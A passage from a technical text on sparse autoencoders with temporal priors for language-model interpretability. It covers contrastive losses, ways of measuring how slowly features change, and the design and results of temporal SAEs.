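Both theorems motivate priors based on time, but neither covers SAEs trained on language models. The time-contrastive theorem requires as many outputs as the data have dimensions, while an SAE may extract 16,000 features from 768 dimensions. The other assumes Gaussian latents, while SAE features are zero on most tokens. Independence is also doubtful in text, where subject, style and vocabulary vary together.

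### Picking the true continuation

Contrastive predictive coding, by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, also replaces the penalty with a classification task. A network summarises the signal so far in a context vector $c$. It then has to pick the true continuation, some steps ahead, from $N$ candidates. One candidate, the positive, comes from $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of continuations given the context. The other $N-1$ are negatives from the general distribution $p(x)$. A learned function $f(x, c) > 0$ scores each candidate, and the loss, called InfoNCE, is the usual one for classification:

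$$\mathcal{L}_N = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(x_{+}, c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j, c)}\right]$$

where $x_{+}$ is the positive. Bayes' rule gives the best possible scores. If candidate $i$ is the positive, the probability of seeing this set of candidates is $p(x_i \mid c)$ times the product of $p(x_l)$ over all the others. Before seeing them, every position is equally likely to hold the positive, so

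$$P(i \text{ is positive}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid c)\prod_{l \ne i} p(x_l)}{\sum_j p(x_j \mid c)\prod_{l \ne j} p(x_l)} = \frac{p(x_i \mid c)\,/\,p(x_i)}{\sum_j p(x_j \mid c)\,/\,p(x_j)}$$

The second step divides the numerator and denominator by the product of all the $p(x_l)$. Comparing the result with the loss shows that the best $f$ is proportional to $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$, the factor by which the context changes a candidate's probability. Anything equally likely with and without the context cancels out of this ratio.

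A constant code gives all $N$ candidates the same score, so the loss $\mathcal{L}_N$ is $\log N$. To lower the loss, the code has to carry information that the context and continuation share. Van den Oord and his co-authors prove that this shared (mutual) information is at least $\log N - \mathcal{L}_N$.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that InfoNCE is not a valid measurement of mutual information, although this bound has led many people to read it as one. If the true value is 2 bits, the estimate can't exceed 1.19 bits with four candidates or 1.93 with 64. Training also determines the ratio only up to a factor that can differ from one context to the next. Ryu and colleagues corrected the loss so that it does measure mutual information, but the learned features were no better. The loss is apparently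 useful because of the ratio, which depends on where the negatives come from.

### How much the loss can gain

Temporal SAEs use a version of InfoNCE in which the score is $e$ raised to the cosine similarity of two codes, without a temperature, the small number by which contrastive methods commonly divide the similarity. The figures in this subsection and the table below are arithmetic, not measurements. Take 1,024 pairs of adjacent tokens, each from a different text, and consider the loss in one direction, where each code has to pick out its partner from 1,024 candidates. Let $a$ be its similarity to its partner and $b$ its similarity to each of the 1,023 strangers. The loss is

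$$\log\!\big(1 + 1023\,e^{\,b-a}\big) \approx 6.93 - (a - b)$$

SAE features are never negative, so both similarities lie between 0 and 1. When all codes are identical, $a = b = 1$ and the loss is about 6.93, the natural logarithm of 1,024. When partners match perfectly and all other pairs are orthogonal, $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and the loss is about 5.93. Perfect codes therefore lower the loss by only about 1, and raise the probability assigned to the correct partner from 1 in 1,024 to only 1 in 377.

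With a temperature of 0.1, the loss would fall from 6.93 to about 0.05, and the pressure on the codes would nearly vanish once partners were easy to identify. Without a temperature, the loss keeps falling almost as fast as the gap $a - b$ widens, so it keeps pushing the codes of different texts apart even when they are already well separated.

### Slow, or merely different from other texts

The gain depends on two similarities, and only the similarity to the partner concerns slowness. The table gives the formula's results for five simple codes whose active features all have a strength of 1.

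| Features in the code | Similarity to partner | Similarity to strangers | Loss | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different token-local feature at each token | 0 | 0 | 6.93 | 0 |
| "English prose", active in every text | 1 | 1 | 6.93 | 0 |
| One of ten equally common topics | 1 | 1 for a tenth of them, otherwise 0 | 6.09 | 0.84 |
| One feature for each document | 1 | 0 | 5.93 | 1.00 |
| One feature for each document, plus "English prose" | 1 | 0.5 | 6.43 | 0.50 |

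The "English prose" feature never changes, so no feature could be slower, yet it yields exactly the same gain as token-local features that change at every token. Adding it to a code that already identifies the document halves the gain, because it makes different documents look more alike. A feature that identifies a single document is just as slow as "English prose" and yields the full gain. A loss with negatives from other texts therefore favours features that are stable within a text but differ between texts. This follows from the ratio $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$, since an English context makes English no more likely when every candidate is English.

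The same problem occurs in research on video. *H-JEPA* (2026) defines *slow-feature collapse* as a code that depends only on what stays fixed during an episode, such as the lighting, and so is constant within each episode. Ordinary safeguards against collapse don't exclude it. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) considers an encoder that copies the background noise in videos where the noise is fixed within each video but differs between videos. The code doesn't change within a video, so the next code can be predicted with zero error. The codes vary across the batch because the videos have different noise, and their entries are uncorrelated because the noise values are independent. All three parts of the VICReg loss are therefore zero, although the encoder ignores everything that moves. The same encoder also minimises InfoNCE in the limit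 of many negatives.

*H-JEPA* points out that this shows the useless code reaches the minimum, but not that training leads to it. Experiments by Sobal and his co-authors suggest that it does. They used sequences of 17 frames with noise and one moving dot, and tested whether a linear probe could read the dot's position from the code. Both kinds of loss worked when the noise changed at every frame, and both failed when it was fixed. Reconstruction still worked with fixed noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot, presumably because leaving out the dot makes the reconstruction less accurate.

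Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, traced the failure to the negatives by keeping InfoNCE and changing only where the negatives came from. With negatives from other videos and strong fixed noise, the probe did little better than random guessing, and longer videos didn't help. With negatives from other moments of the same video, the probe came close to a network trained directly on the dot's position, because the noise was the same in the positive and the negatives and encoding it didn't help tell them apart. Videos of a real pendulum showed the same pattern. Same-video negatives helped least when the noise changed over about the length of the video, and they require videos that show a wide range of the system's states.

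The effect is milder in speech. Van den Oord and his co-authors trained on recordings of 251 speakers, with one speaker per recording. A linear classifier on their codes identified the speaker with 97.4% accuracy and the current speech sound, out of 41, with 64.6% accuracy. Accuracy on speech sounds fell to 57.3% when all negatives came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and was 65.2% when they all came from the same recording. The drop from 64.6% to 57.3% is much less severe than the breakdown with the dot, so a code can hold both kinds of information if it has room and both help to identify the positive.

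The lesson is less clear for SAEs than for video. An SAE also has to reconstruct the activation, which protects fast features to some extent. It also has too few features to give each of millions of training texts its own, although a few features for topic, style and format could together identify most texts in a batch. If the negatives came from the same text, all the slow codes in the table would score 6.93, including the one for topics, because everything that is constant throughout a text cancels. That would remove too much, since the subject of a text is often what researchers want to find, unlike the fixed background of a video, which is a nuisance.

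Mixing negatives from the same trajectory with the usual ones may be the better choice. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) does this and controls the share of same-trajectory negatives with a single setting. For text, a small share of negatives from the same document would probably still reward features that encode the document's subject, while giving more weight to features that change from one section to the next.

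## What it means for a feature to be slow, and how it is measured

Testing whether a prior has made features slower requires a measure of slowness. Researchers use several, and these can give conflicting results for the same feature. Two invented features in a ten-token text show how. Feature A switches on once and stays on for five tokens, as a topic feature might. Feature B is active on two isolated tokens, as a token-local feature for a common word might be.

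| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Lag-one autocorrelation

Slow feature analysis in effect maximises the lag-one autocorrelation of its outputs. For a feature with strengths $f_1, \dots, f_T$ and mean $\bar f$, it is

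$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (f_t - \bar f)(f_{t+1} - \bar f)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (f_t - \bar f)^2}$$

A feature is slow in this sense if, when it is above its mean at one token, it tends to be above its mean at the next. Feature A has a mean of 2, and its strength is always 2 above or 2 below that. Seven of the nine neighbouring pairs lie on the same side of the mean and contribute +4 each, and the other two contribute −4 each. The sum is 20 and the squared deviations add up to 40, so $\rho_1 = 20/40 = 0.5$. Feature B has a mean of 0.8. It is silent at both tokens in five pairs, which contribute 0.64 each, and at only one token in the other four, which contribute −2.56 each, so $\rho_1 = -7.04/25.6 \approx -0.28$.

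Slow feature analysis works almost as well without its zero-mean constraint. Seabrook and Wiskott (2024), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, show that if the allowed functions can produce a constant, the first output becomes a useless constant and the later outputs are the usual ones. The mean matters more when scoring a single SAE feature. Without subtracting it, feature A would score 0.8 and feature B would score 0, while a feature with the same strength at every token would score 0.9, or almost 1 in a long text. With the mean subtracted, the constant feature's score is undefined because both sums are zero.

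Autocorrelation also depends on which mean one subtracts. If a feature is constant within each document but differs between documents, its autocorrelation is undefined within each document but close to 1 when one pools the documents and subtracts a common mean.

### Length of unbroken activity

One can also count how many tokens a feature stays on before it falls silent. Feature A has one run of five tokens and feature B has two runs of one. If a feature is always either off or at one fixed strength, its average run length $L$ and the share $p$ of tokens on which it is active determine its autocorrelation in a long text:

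$$\rho_1 = 1 - \frac{1}{L\,(1-p)}$$

For a rare feature this is about $1 - 1/L$, so runs of 10 tokens give 0.9 and runs of 100 give 0.99. The formula gives 0.6 for feature A and −0.25 for feature B. These differ slightly from the values above because the text has only ten tokens, so its ends affect the result.

Run length is easy to picture, but a single inactive token can change it a lot. If feature A were off on the middle token of its run, its average run length would drop from 5 to 2. Such gaps are likely with BatchTopK, because a feature counts as off even if its strength dips just below the threshold, for example at a comma. Run lengths therefore depend on how many features the SAE may use per token.

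The average run length can also be misleading. A feature with nine runs of one token and one run of 91 has an average run length of 10 tokens, although 91 of its 100 active tokens are in the long run. Averaging over active tokens instead of runs gives about 83.

Run length and lag-one autocorrelation are not useful for a feature that is active at every second token of a long passage. Its runs have length 1 and its autocorrelation is close to −1, but its average activation over a few tokens is steady throughout.

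### The smoothness score

Bhalla and colleagues measure the size of a feature's largest jump. For each text, they take the $n'$ features that are active at least once and compute

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n'} \sum_{j} \max_{t}\ \frac{|f_j(x_t) - f_j(x_{t-1})|}{\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|}$$

The smoothness score is the average of $\Delta$ over many texts, and a lower score means smoother features. Dividing by the change in the activation means that a jump in a feature raises the score less when the activation itself jumps.

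The score measures how abruptly a feature changes and doesn't depend on how long it stays on. Suppose the activation changes by 10 at every step of the example. Features A and B both have a largest jump of 4, so both score 0.4, even though A stays on five times as long per run. A feature that climbed to 4 in steps of 1 and immediately came back down in steps of 1 would score 0.1, although it would be at full strength for only one token.

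The score also depends on scale. Halving all strengths of feature A lowers its largest jump to 2 and its score to 0.2, but leaves the autocorrelation and run length unchanged. An SAE can offset the smaller strengths with longer decoder columns, as it can under a penalty on change, so scores are only comparable between SAEs that handle column length the same way.

Bhalla and colleagues describe the score as an average Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. While a feature stays active, its strength can change by at most the length of its encoder weights times the change in the activation. The change can exceed that limit only when the feature switches on or off, because its strength then jumps between zero and a value at or above the threshold. Features with short encoder weights will therefore tend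 to score as smooth regardless of the text.

The maximum can also rise but not fall as a text gets longer, so scores from texts of 100 and 1,000 tokens are not directly comparable.

### Elevation along the feature's direction

The measures so far use only the strengths that the SAE assigns. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, return to the activation itself. They take the feature's decoder column, scaled to length one, as the direction $d_j$, and compute the projection $p_{j,t} = d_j^\top x_t$ at every token, whether the feature is active there or not. The empirical persistence at lag $\tau$ is

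$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_{j,t+\tau} \mid f_j(x_t) > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}[p_{j,t}]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_{j,t} \mid f_j(x_t) > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}[p_{j,t}]}$$

If the projection averages 1 over all tokens, 5 where the feature is active, and 2 at positions sixteen tokens later, then $R_j(16) = (2-1)/(5-1) = 0.25$, so a quarter of the rise remains. Rescaling the feature does not change $R_j$. A feature is slow in this sense if the projection onto its direction takes many tokens to return to the average.

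A high value of $R_j$ can have several causes, which the formula does not distinguish. The feature may still be on at $t+\tau$, because every active token counts as a starting point, including those in the middle of a run. If the projection consisted only of the feature's strength, $R_j(1)$ would be 0.6 for feature A and −0.25 for feature B, the same values the run-length formula gives for the autocorrelation. Testing whether the direction stays elevated after the feature has switched off would require keeping only the cases where the feature is off at $t+\tau$.

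The feature may also have turned off and then on again. For example, a token-local feature for the word "function" in program code can have a high value 200 tokens later because the text is still code and the word recurs.

The projection may also stay high because a related feature has taken over, as the feature for "Lily" took over from the feature for girls in the children's stories. This can happen because sixteen thousand directions cannot all be perpendicular in a space of 768 dimensions.

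The measure also leaves out rare features. Luo and colleagues require at least 256 active tokens per feature, at least 64 usable starting points at each of eight lags up to 512, and a rise clearly above zero, because dividing by a rise near zero would give meaningless values. One of their analyses uses 128 documents of at most 1,024 tokens, so a feature has to be active on at least one token in 512 to qualify. The average feature in such a dictionary is active on about one in 800, so the median of $R_j$ describes the more frequent features.

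### A learned persistence coefficient

In the persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues, slowness is a parameter of the model. The encoder produces a sparse strength $a_{j,t}$ at each token as usual, but the decoder reads a state $h_{j,t}$ that carries part of its previous value forward:

$$h_{j,t} = \lambda_j\, h_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_{j,t}$$

Training adjusts each feature's persistence coefficient $\lambda_j$ to improve reconstruction, up to a limit of 0.999. After the feature's last active token, its state is multiplied by $\lambda_j$ at each token, so the state's half-life is $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda_j$ tokens.

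| Persistence coefficient | Where it occurs | Half-life in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 | Median feature on Pythia-160M | 0.34 |
| 0.70 | A slow Pythia feature for ethnic diversity and discrimination | about 2 |
| 0.918 | A slow Gemma 2 2B feature for cosmology | about 8 |
| 0.999 | The upper limit | about 693 |

A half-life of eight tokens is short for a feature meant to follow a topic. But a feature with a short half-life can stay active for a long time if it keeps being reactivated, because the half-life describes only how the state decays without new activity. For example, if the encoder activates a feature with $\lambda = 0.13$ at strength 4 on 200 tokens in a row, its state is 3.5 at the first token, 3.9 at the second and practically 4 from then until the last, after which it drops to 0.5.

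A single active token has little effect on a state with a long half-life. At $\lambda = 0.999$, one token of strength 4 raises the state by 0.004. Half-lives near the limit are also extrapolations, since the training sequences are only 256 tokens long and a state with this $\lambda$ loses just 23% of its value over that length.

The other measures make a feature look slower when applied to its state. With $\lambda = 0.918$, feature B's state is above zero from position 3 to the end, its largest jump is 0.33 instead of 4, and its lag-one autocorrelation is 0.53 instead of −0.28. It looks slower than the original feature A, although the encoder still responds to only two isolated words. The state is a running average, which slow feature analysis forbids. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that slow states are smooth partly by construction, and they report scores for both the states and the strengths.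 On Pythia-160M, the states of the slowest 1% of features have a smoothness score of 0.047, while the strengths used to compute them score 0.206.

### Strength, direction and information

"The feature persists" can mean that its sparse strength stays above zero, that its direction stays elevated in the activation although the feature is off, or that a probe can still decode the information. One of these can be true while another is false, as the opening of "The keys that the man left on the table are old" illustrates. The example assumes a "plural noun" feature whose direction has an average projection of 1, and a probe that predicts whether the main subject is plural. The numbers are again invented.

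| Token | keys | that | the | man | left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of "plural noun" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection on its direction | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the probe | 99% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 94% |

The feature's strength lasts for one token. The value along its direction stays above average for two more tokens and returns to average at "man". The probe still succeeds at "left" because the model has stored the subject's number along other directions. Someone who looked only at the feature would wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the number.

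Even a failed probe would not prove that. When the model has to predict the verb, attention can fetch the information from the activation at "keys", even if none of the activations in between contain it. The result also depends on how the probe is trained. Luo and colleagues took existing transcripts of AI agents, some of which contained planted instructions, trained a probe at the last token of the planted text, and applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later. This tests whether the information is still in the same form, whereas training a new probe at each distance would test whether it is present in any linear form.

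Probes of a persistent SAE's state are also harder to interpret because $h_t$ may contain information from earlier tokens that is not present in $x_t$. Luo and colleagues suspect that both the carried state and renewed activity of the same features contributed to the result of their test. Setting the state to zero at the end of the planted text would separate the two effects.

### Choosing a measure

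Run length is the natural choice for someone reading a text feature by feature, since it is what they will see. Autocorrelation suits comparisons between features that differ in strength or frequency. The smoothness score can show whether a prior has removed abrupt jumps, if the SAEs share a scale and the texts are the same length. Empirical persistence is better for questions about the language model, because it doesn't depend on whether the SAE activates the feature later on. The persistence coefficient ranks the features of one trained dictionary. For monitoring, which aims to detect something from hundreds of tokens earlier, the probe's accuracy at that distance is more relevant than any of these measures.

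To measure persistence across passages rather than tokens, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, compare adjacent chunks of a document, each 32 to 512 tokens long. Their persistence lift is the probability that a feature is active in both chunks, minus the same probability for chunks of matching length from different documents. If one active token is enough to count a chunk as active, features A and B again get the same result, because each is active on at least one of the first five tokens and at least one of the last five.

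The subtraction removes features that are active everywhere, but the lift still depends on how often a feature is active. A feature that is active throughout a share $p$ of all documents, and never elsewhere, has a lift of $p - p^2$. That is 0.25 for $p = 0.5$, 0.09 for $p = 0.1$ and about 0.001 for $p = 0.001$, although all three features are perfectly persistent. Dividing by $p - p^2$ would turn the lift into a correlation and remove the difference.

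Results on different measures are therefore hard to compare, and even the ranking of methods can change. Bhalla and colleagues checked their smoothness score against three alternatives. One compares the power in the upper and lower halves of the frequency range, another repeatedly splits the series into averages and differences (wavelets), and the third compares the series' variance before and after averaging over eight tokens. The high-level group of their temporal SAE was smoother than the corresponding part of a Matryoshka SAE on all four measures, but the gap was 3% for frequencies, a third for the smoothness score and about half for the other two. Over the whole dictionary, the temporal SAE was smoother on the smoothness score but slightly less smooth on the wavelet measure.

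Studies that use the same measure can also disagree. Bhalla and colleagues found that the temporal SAE's high-level group was smoother than its low-level group on Pythia-160M. Luo and colleagues trained their own version on the same model, used the same score, and found the reverse.

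## Temporal sparse autoencoders: a contrastive loss between adjacent tokens

A temporal SAE is an ordinary SAE that is also trained to give adjacent tokens similar codes in part of its dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues published the method in October 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They criticize existing dictionaries for devoting many features to single words. For one public Matryoshka SAE, they list more than 50 features that respond to the word "the". They attribute this to SAE training, which ignores the order of tokens, rather than to language models holding little besides surface patterns.

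(The name is ambiguous. *Priors in Time* also uses "Temporal SAE" for its own method, better known as Temporal Feature Analysis, which works quite differently.)

### High-level and low-level variables

The method rests on a simple picture of how text comes about. A speaker chooses each token $\tau_t$ in view of the text so far and two sets of hidden variables:

$$\tau_t = \phi(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_{t-1},\, h_t,\, l_t)$$

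The high-level variables $h_t$ describe properties that don't depend on the particular token, such as the subject matter and the speaker's intent, while the low-level variables $l_t$ describe token-specific properties, such as a word's grammatical gender. Bhalla and colleagues suppose that a language model reading the text encodes both in its activation $x_t$. They then make two assumptions.

The first assumption, temporal consistency, is that any two tokens from the same text have similar high-level variables, $h_t \approx h_{t'}$. It draws on 2004 work by Thomas Griffiths and colleagues, who combined a topic model with a model of syntax and argued that distant parts of a document share their subject matter, while syntax depends mostly on nearby words.

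The second is that the activation is the sum of a high-level part and a low-level part, $x_t = g_H(h_t) + g_L(l_t)$, and that the high-level part alone is within some distance $\epsilon$ of the activation.

Taken literally, the two assumptions imply that the activations of neighbouring tokens are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. If $h_t$ is exactly the same at both tokens, then $g_H(h_t)$ is a single point, and both activations lie within $\epsilon$ of it. But the activations of neighbouring words can differ a great deal, so either $\epsilon$ is large and the high-level part is a poor reconstruction, or the high-level part varies from token to token. The training objective rewards the high-level part both for reconstructing accurately and for staying similar between adjacent tokens, and this conflict shows up later in the results on syntax.

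*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) raises a different doubt, reporting that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs commonly activate at scattered positions across a text rather than varying smoothly. This doesn't directly contradict temporal consistency, which is a claim about what the language model represents, not about the features an SAE extracts. An ordinary SAE might split a steady signal into scattered activations, which the prior would correct. But if the signal itself is intermittent, the prior would favour other features or make these look more continuous than they are.

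### The split dictionary

The temporal SAE assigns the first 20% of its features to a high-level group and the remaining 80% to a low-level group. With 16,384 features, that is about 3,277 and 13,107. Write $z_t$ for the high-level code, the strengths of the first group at token $t$. As in a Matryoshka SAE with two levels, there are two reconstruction losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_H = \big\|x_t - (W^{\text{dec}}_H z_t + b_{\text{dec}})\big\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_L = \big\|x_t - (W^{\text{dec}} f(x_t) + b_{\text{dec}})\big\|^2$$

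The first requires the high-level group to reconstruct the activation alone. The second uses the whole dictionary, so the low-level group learns to reconstruct what the high-level group misses. Nothing requires the low-level features to change quickly, but Bhalla and colleagues expect that they will, because what remains should be mostly fluctuating detail.

The contrastive term applies only to the high-level code. Training loads activations in adjacent pairs, $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, and shuffles the pairs so that a batch of $N$ pairs covers many texts. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the current code of pair $i$ and the previous code of pair $j$. The loss is InfoNCE in both directions:

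$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \log \frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The first sum penalizes failing to match each current token to its own predecessor, and the second penalizes failing to match each predecessor to its successor. The full objective adds $\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$, with $\alpha = 1$, to the reconstruction losses and the usual small term that revives unused features. Training takes more memory because every batch must also hold the previous tokens' activations.

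### One training step

Suppose a batch has only three pairs, from a biology text, a court ruling and a computer program. The encoder turns all six activations into feature strengths, and BatchTopK keeps the largest. The two reconstruction losses follow for the three current tokens. The step then compares the high-level codes, with these invented similarities:

| | Previous token: biology | Previous token: ruling | Previous token: program |
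| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current token: biology | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Current token: ruling | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Current token: program | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the softmax gives the correct partner a probability of $e^{0.6}/(e^{0.6}+e^{0.1}+e^{0}) = 0.46$, so the loss for that row is 0.77. The loss averages 0.77 over the rows and 0.77 over the columns, for a total of 1.54. The total would be 2.20 for a constant code and 1.10 for perfectly separated pairs.

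The gradient from the first row raises the similarity of the biology pair with a weight of 0.54 and lowers the similarities to the ruling and the program with weights of 0.28 and 0.25. This updates the encoder weights of the high-level group. The contrastive loss doesn't include the decoder, so it affects when high-level features are active, while only the reconstruction loss determines their decoder directions.

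Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the codes, so shrinking all strengths to make changes look small doesn't lower the loss. But this means the contrastive loss stabilizes only the relative strengths of the active features. If every high-level feature triples in strength from one token to the next, the similarity is still 1 and the loss doesn't penalize the change, although the smoothness score would count each of those jumps.

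### A linear version of the loss

In an appendix, Bhalla and colleagues point out that standard contrastive losses suit codes that can point in opposite directions. SAE codes can't, and the similarities between strangers are mostly close to 0, which makes a simpler loss possible. One term of the original is

$$\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} = s_{ii} - \log \sum_j e^{s_{ij}}$$

For small $s$, $e^{s} \approx 1 + s$, so the sum is about $N(1+\bar s_i)$, where $\bar s_i$ is the average similarity of code $i$ to all $N$ candidates. Its logarithm is about $\log N + \bar s_i$. Dropping the constant and averaging over the batch gives, for one direction,

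$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ii} + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}$$

The printed version counts an extra 1 in each term of the second sum, which changes only a constant. In the example above, this loss with the constant restored is 0.73, compared with 0.77 for the exact loss. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this loss could fit the geometry of SAE codes better and be faster to optimise, but leave it as future work.

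One more step, which they don't take, connects the linear loss to slow feature analysis. Scale every code to length one and call the current codes $u_i$ and the previous codes $v_i$, so that $s_{ij} = u_i^\top v_j$. The second sum is then the product of the average current code and the average previous code, and the loss becomes

$$-\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i^\top v_i - \bar u^\top \bar v\Big) = -\sum_k \operatorname{Cov}(u_k, v_k)$$

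where $k$ runs over the high-level features. Minimising it maximises the features' total lag-one autocovariance, pooled over many texts. Slow feature analysis maximises lag-one autocorrelation, with every output held to unit variance. Here no single feature has a fixed variance. Each scaled code has length one, so the features active at a token share a fixed total.

The exact loss probably behaves much like the linear one. With similarities between 0 and 1 and no temperature, the most similar negative is pushed away at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as strongly as the least similar one, so the loss hardly concentrates on the most similar negatives. Batch size should matter little for the same reason, since it changes the constant in the loss but barely changes the gradients.

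### Smoothness moved, not gained

Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal, Matryoshka and plain BatchTopK SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using text from the Pile, a large public corpus. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, with an average of 20 active per token. The Matryoshka SAE had the same 20/80 split as the temporal SAE, so it is the natural control for the contrastive loss.

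| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Features in use | Smoothness, all | First 20% | Other 80% | Interpretability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, temporal | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma, temporal | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
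| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |

The temporal SAE loses at most 0.01 in variance explained. Its high-level group is clearly smoother than the first group of the Matryoshka SAE (a lower score means smoother features), but its low-level group is rougher. Over the whole dictionary, all three methods have nearly the same score. The contrastive loss seems to have sorted features by speed more than it slowed them down. This sorting is still useful to someone who wants to look only at the slow features.

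Temporal sparse autoencoders seem to score slightly lower on interpretability than BatchTopK. On Pythia, the score falls from 0.85 for BatchTopK to 0.81 for the temporal autoencoder. Chanin's repeated scoring suggested that gaps above about 0.016 can be real, and Luo and colleagues also found a drop of 0.04, from 0.91 to 0.87, when they retrained both methods on Pythia. On Gemma, Bhalla and colleagues measured no drop, and Luo and colleagues measured a drop of 0.02.

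On a test of absorption, the effect that kept the feature for girls from activating on "Lily", the temporal SAE scored 0.24 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.22, a difference far smaller than the spread. By Bhalla and colleagues' own figures, the temporal SAE splits concepts across slightly more features than the Matryoshka SAE (2.19 against 1.96), although they say it splits them across fewer.

The sorting is easiest to see on spliced text. Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopaedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text, and plotted the eight most active features. In the temporal SAE, the dominant features changed at each boundary and stayed fairly steady in between. Features of the other SAEs flickered from token to token or remained active throughout. Some temporal features stayed active into the next, unrelated passage.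 Bhalla and colleagues interpret this as the language model retaining earlier context, which is plausible because the encoder has no memory of earlier tokens.

### Probes for topic, text and part of speech

To find out what the two groups represent, Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on the SAE codes of exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. They used three labels for each token:

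- the subject category of the question, such as professional medicine, as a stand-in for semantics;
- the identity of the question, as a stand-in for context;
- the part of speech, assigned by a standard language-processing library, as a stand-in for syntax.

The probes could use 1, 5, 10 or 20 features, or the full code. The temporal SAE clearly beat both baselines on category and question identity, with little or no loss on part of speech. The same pattern held on both models and on two more text datasets, Wikipedia and FineFineWeb.

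The gain on question identity is unsurprising, because the contrastive loss trains high-level codes to match a token with its neighbour and distinguish it from tokens of other texts, which is almost what a probe for question identity tests. The gain on category is better evidence. When two medical questions are in the same batch, the loss pushes their codes apart because they are different texts, yet the codes still became more informative about the questions' shared subject.

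Probes on each group separately showed that the high-level group captured category and question identity better, as expected. But Bhalla and colleagues found syntax spread equally across the two groups, which they attribute to the nested reconstruction loss. This follows from the problem with the assumptions, because the high-level group has to reconstruct each activation as well as it can by itself, and it can't do so without features for the current word. In the Matryoshka SAE, nearly all the information on all three labels was in the first group. The temporal SAE's low-level features could identify parts of speech by themselves, so the contrastive loss did move some syntax out of the first group, though far from all of it.

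Bhalla and colleagues also trained a temporal SAE on Llama 3.1 8B for a fifth of the usual steps. A two-dimensional map of its features showed similar clusters by subject, but they report no probing results for this SAE.

### What the ablations change

Four variants of the Pythia model show which parts of the design matter. The table gives each variant's difference from the standard temporal SAE, with probes limited to five features on MMLU. For smoothness, a positive difference means the variant's features are rougher.

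| Variant | Features in use | Smoothness, high-level group | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner is a random earlier token | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half of the features are high-level | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of the features are high-level | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Squared difference replaces the contrast | +0.06 | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

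The first variant draws each token's partner from a random position up to 24 tokens back. Adjacent tokens often belong to the same phrase, so features for a phrase or a construction can help match them. At a distance of ten or twenty tokens, those features no longer help, and only features that identify the text do. The codes became better at recognising the individual question (context) and worse at syntax, but no better at recognising the question's subject (semantics). The prior therefore seems to reward belonging to the same text rather than meaning as such.

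The high-level group's smoothness didn't change either, even though what the features encode changed a lot. But the smoothness score doesn't account for how long a feature stays active.

Enlarging the high-level group to half the dictionary has nearly the same effect as pairing each token with a more distant one. Shrinking the group to a tenth of the dictionary barely changes the probe results but leaves more features unused. Increasing either the distance or the group size trades syntactic information for contextual information, so the best setting depends on the purpose.

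The last variant keeps a slowness prior but penalises $\|z_t - z_{t-1}\|^2$ instead of contrasting each pair of adjacent tokens with other texts. The semantics score falls by 0.07 and the context score by 0.10, so much of the benefit comes from the comparison with other texts.

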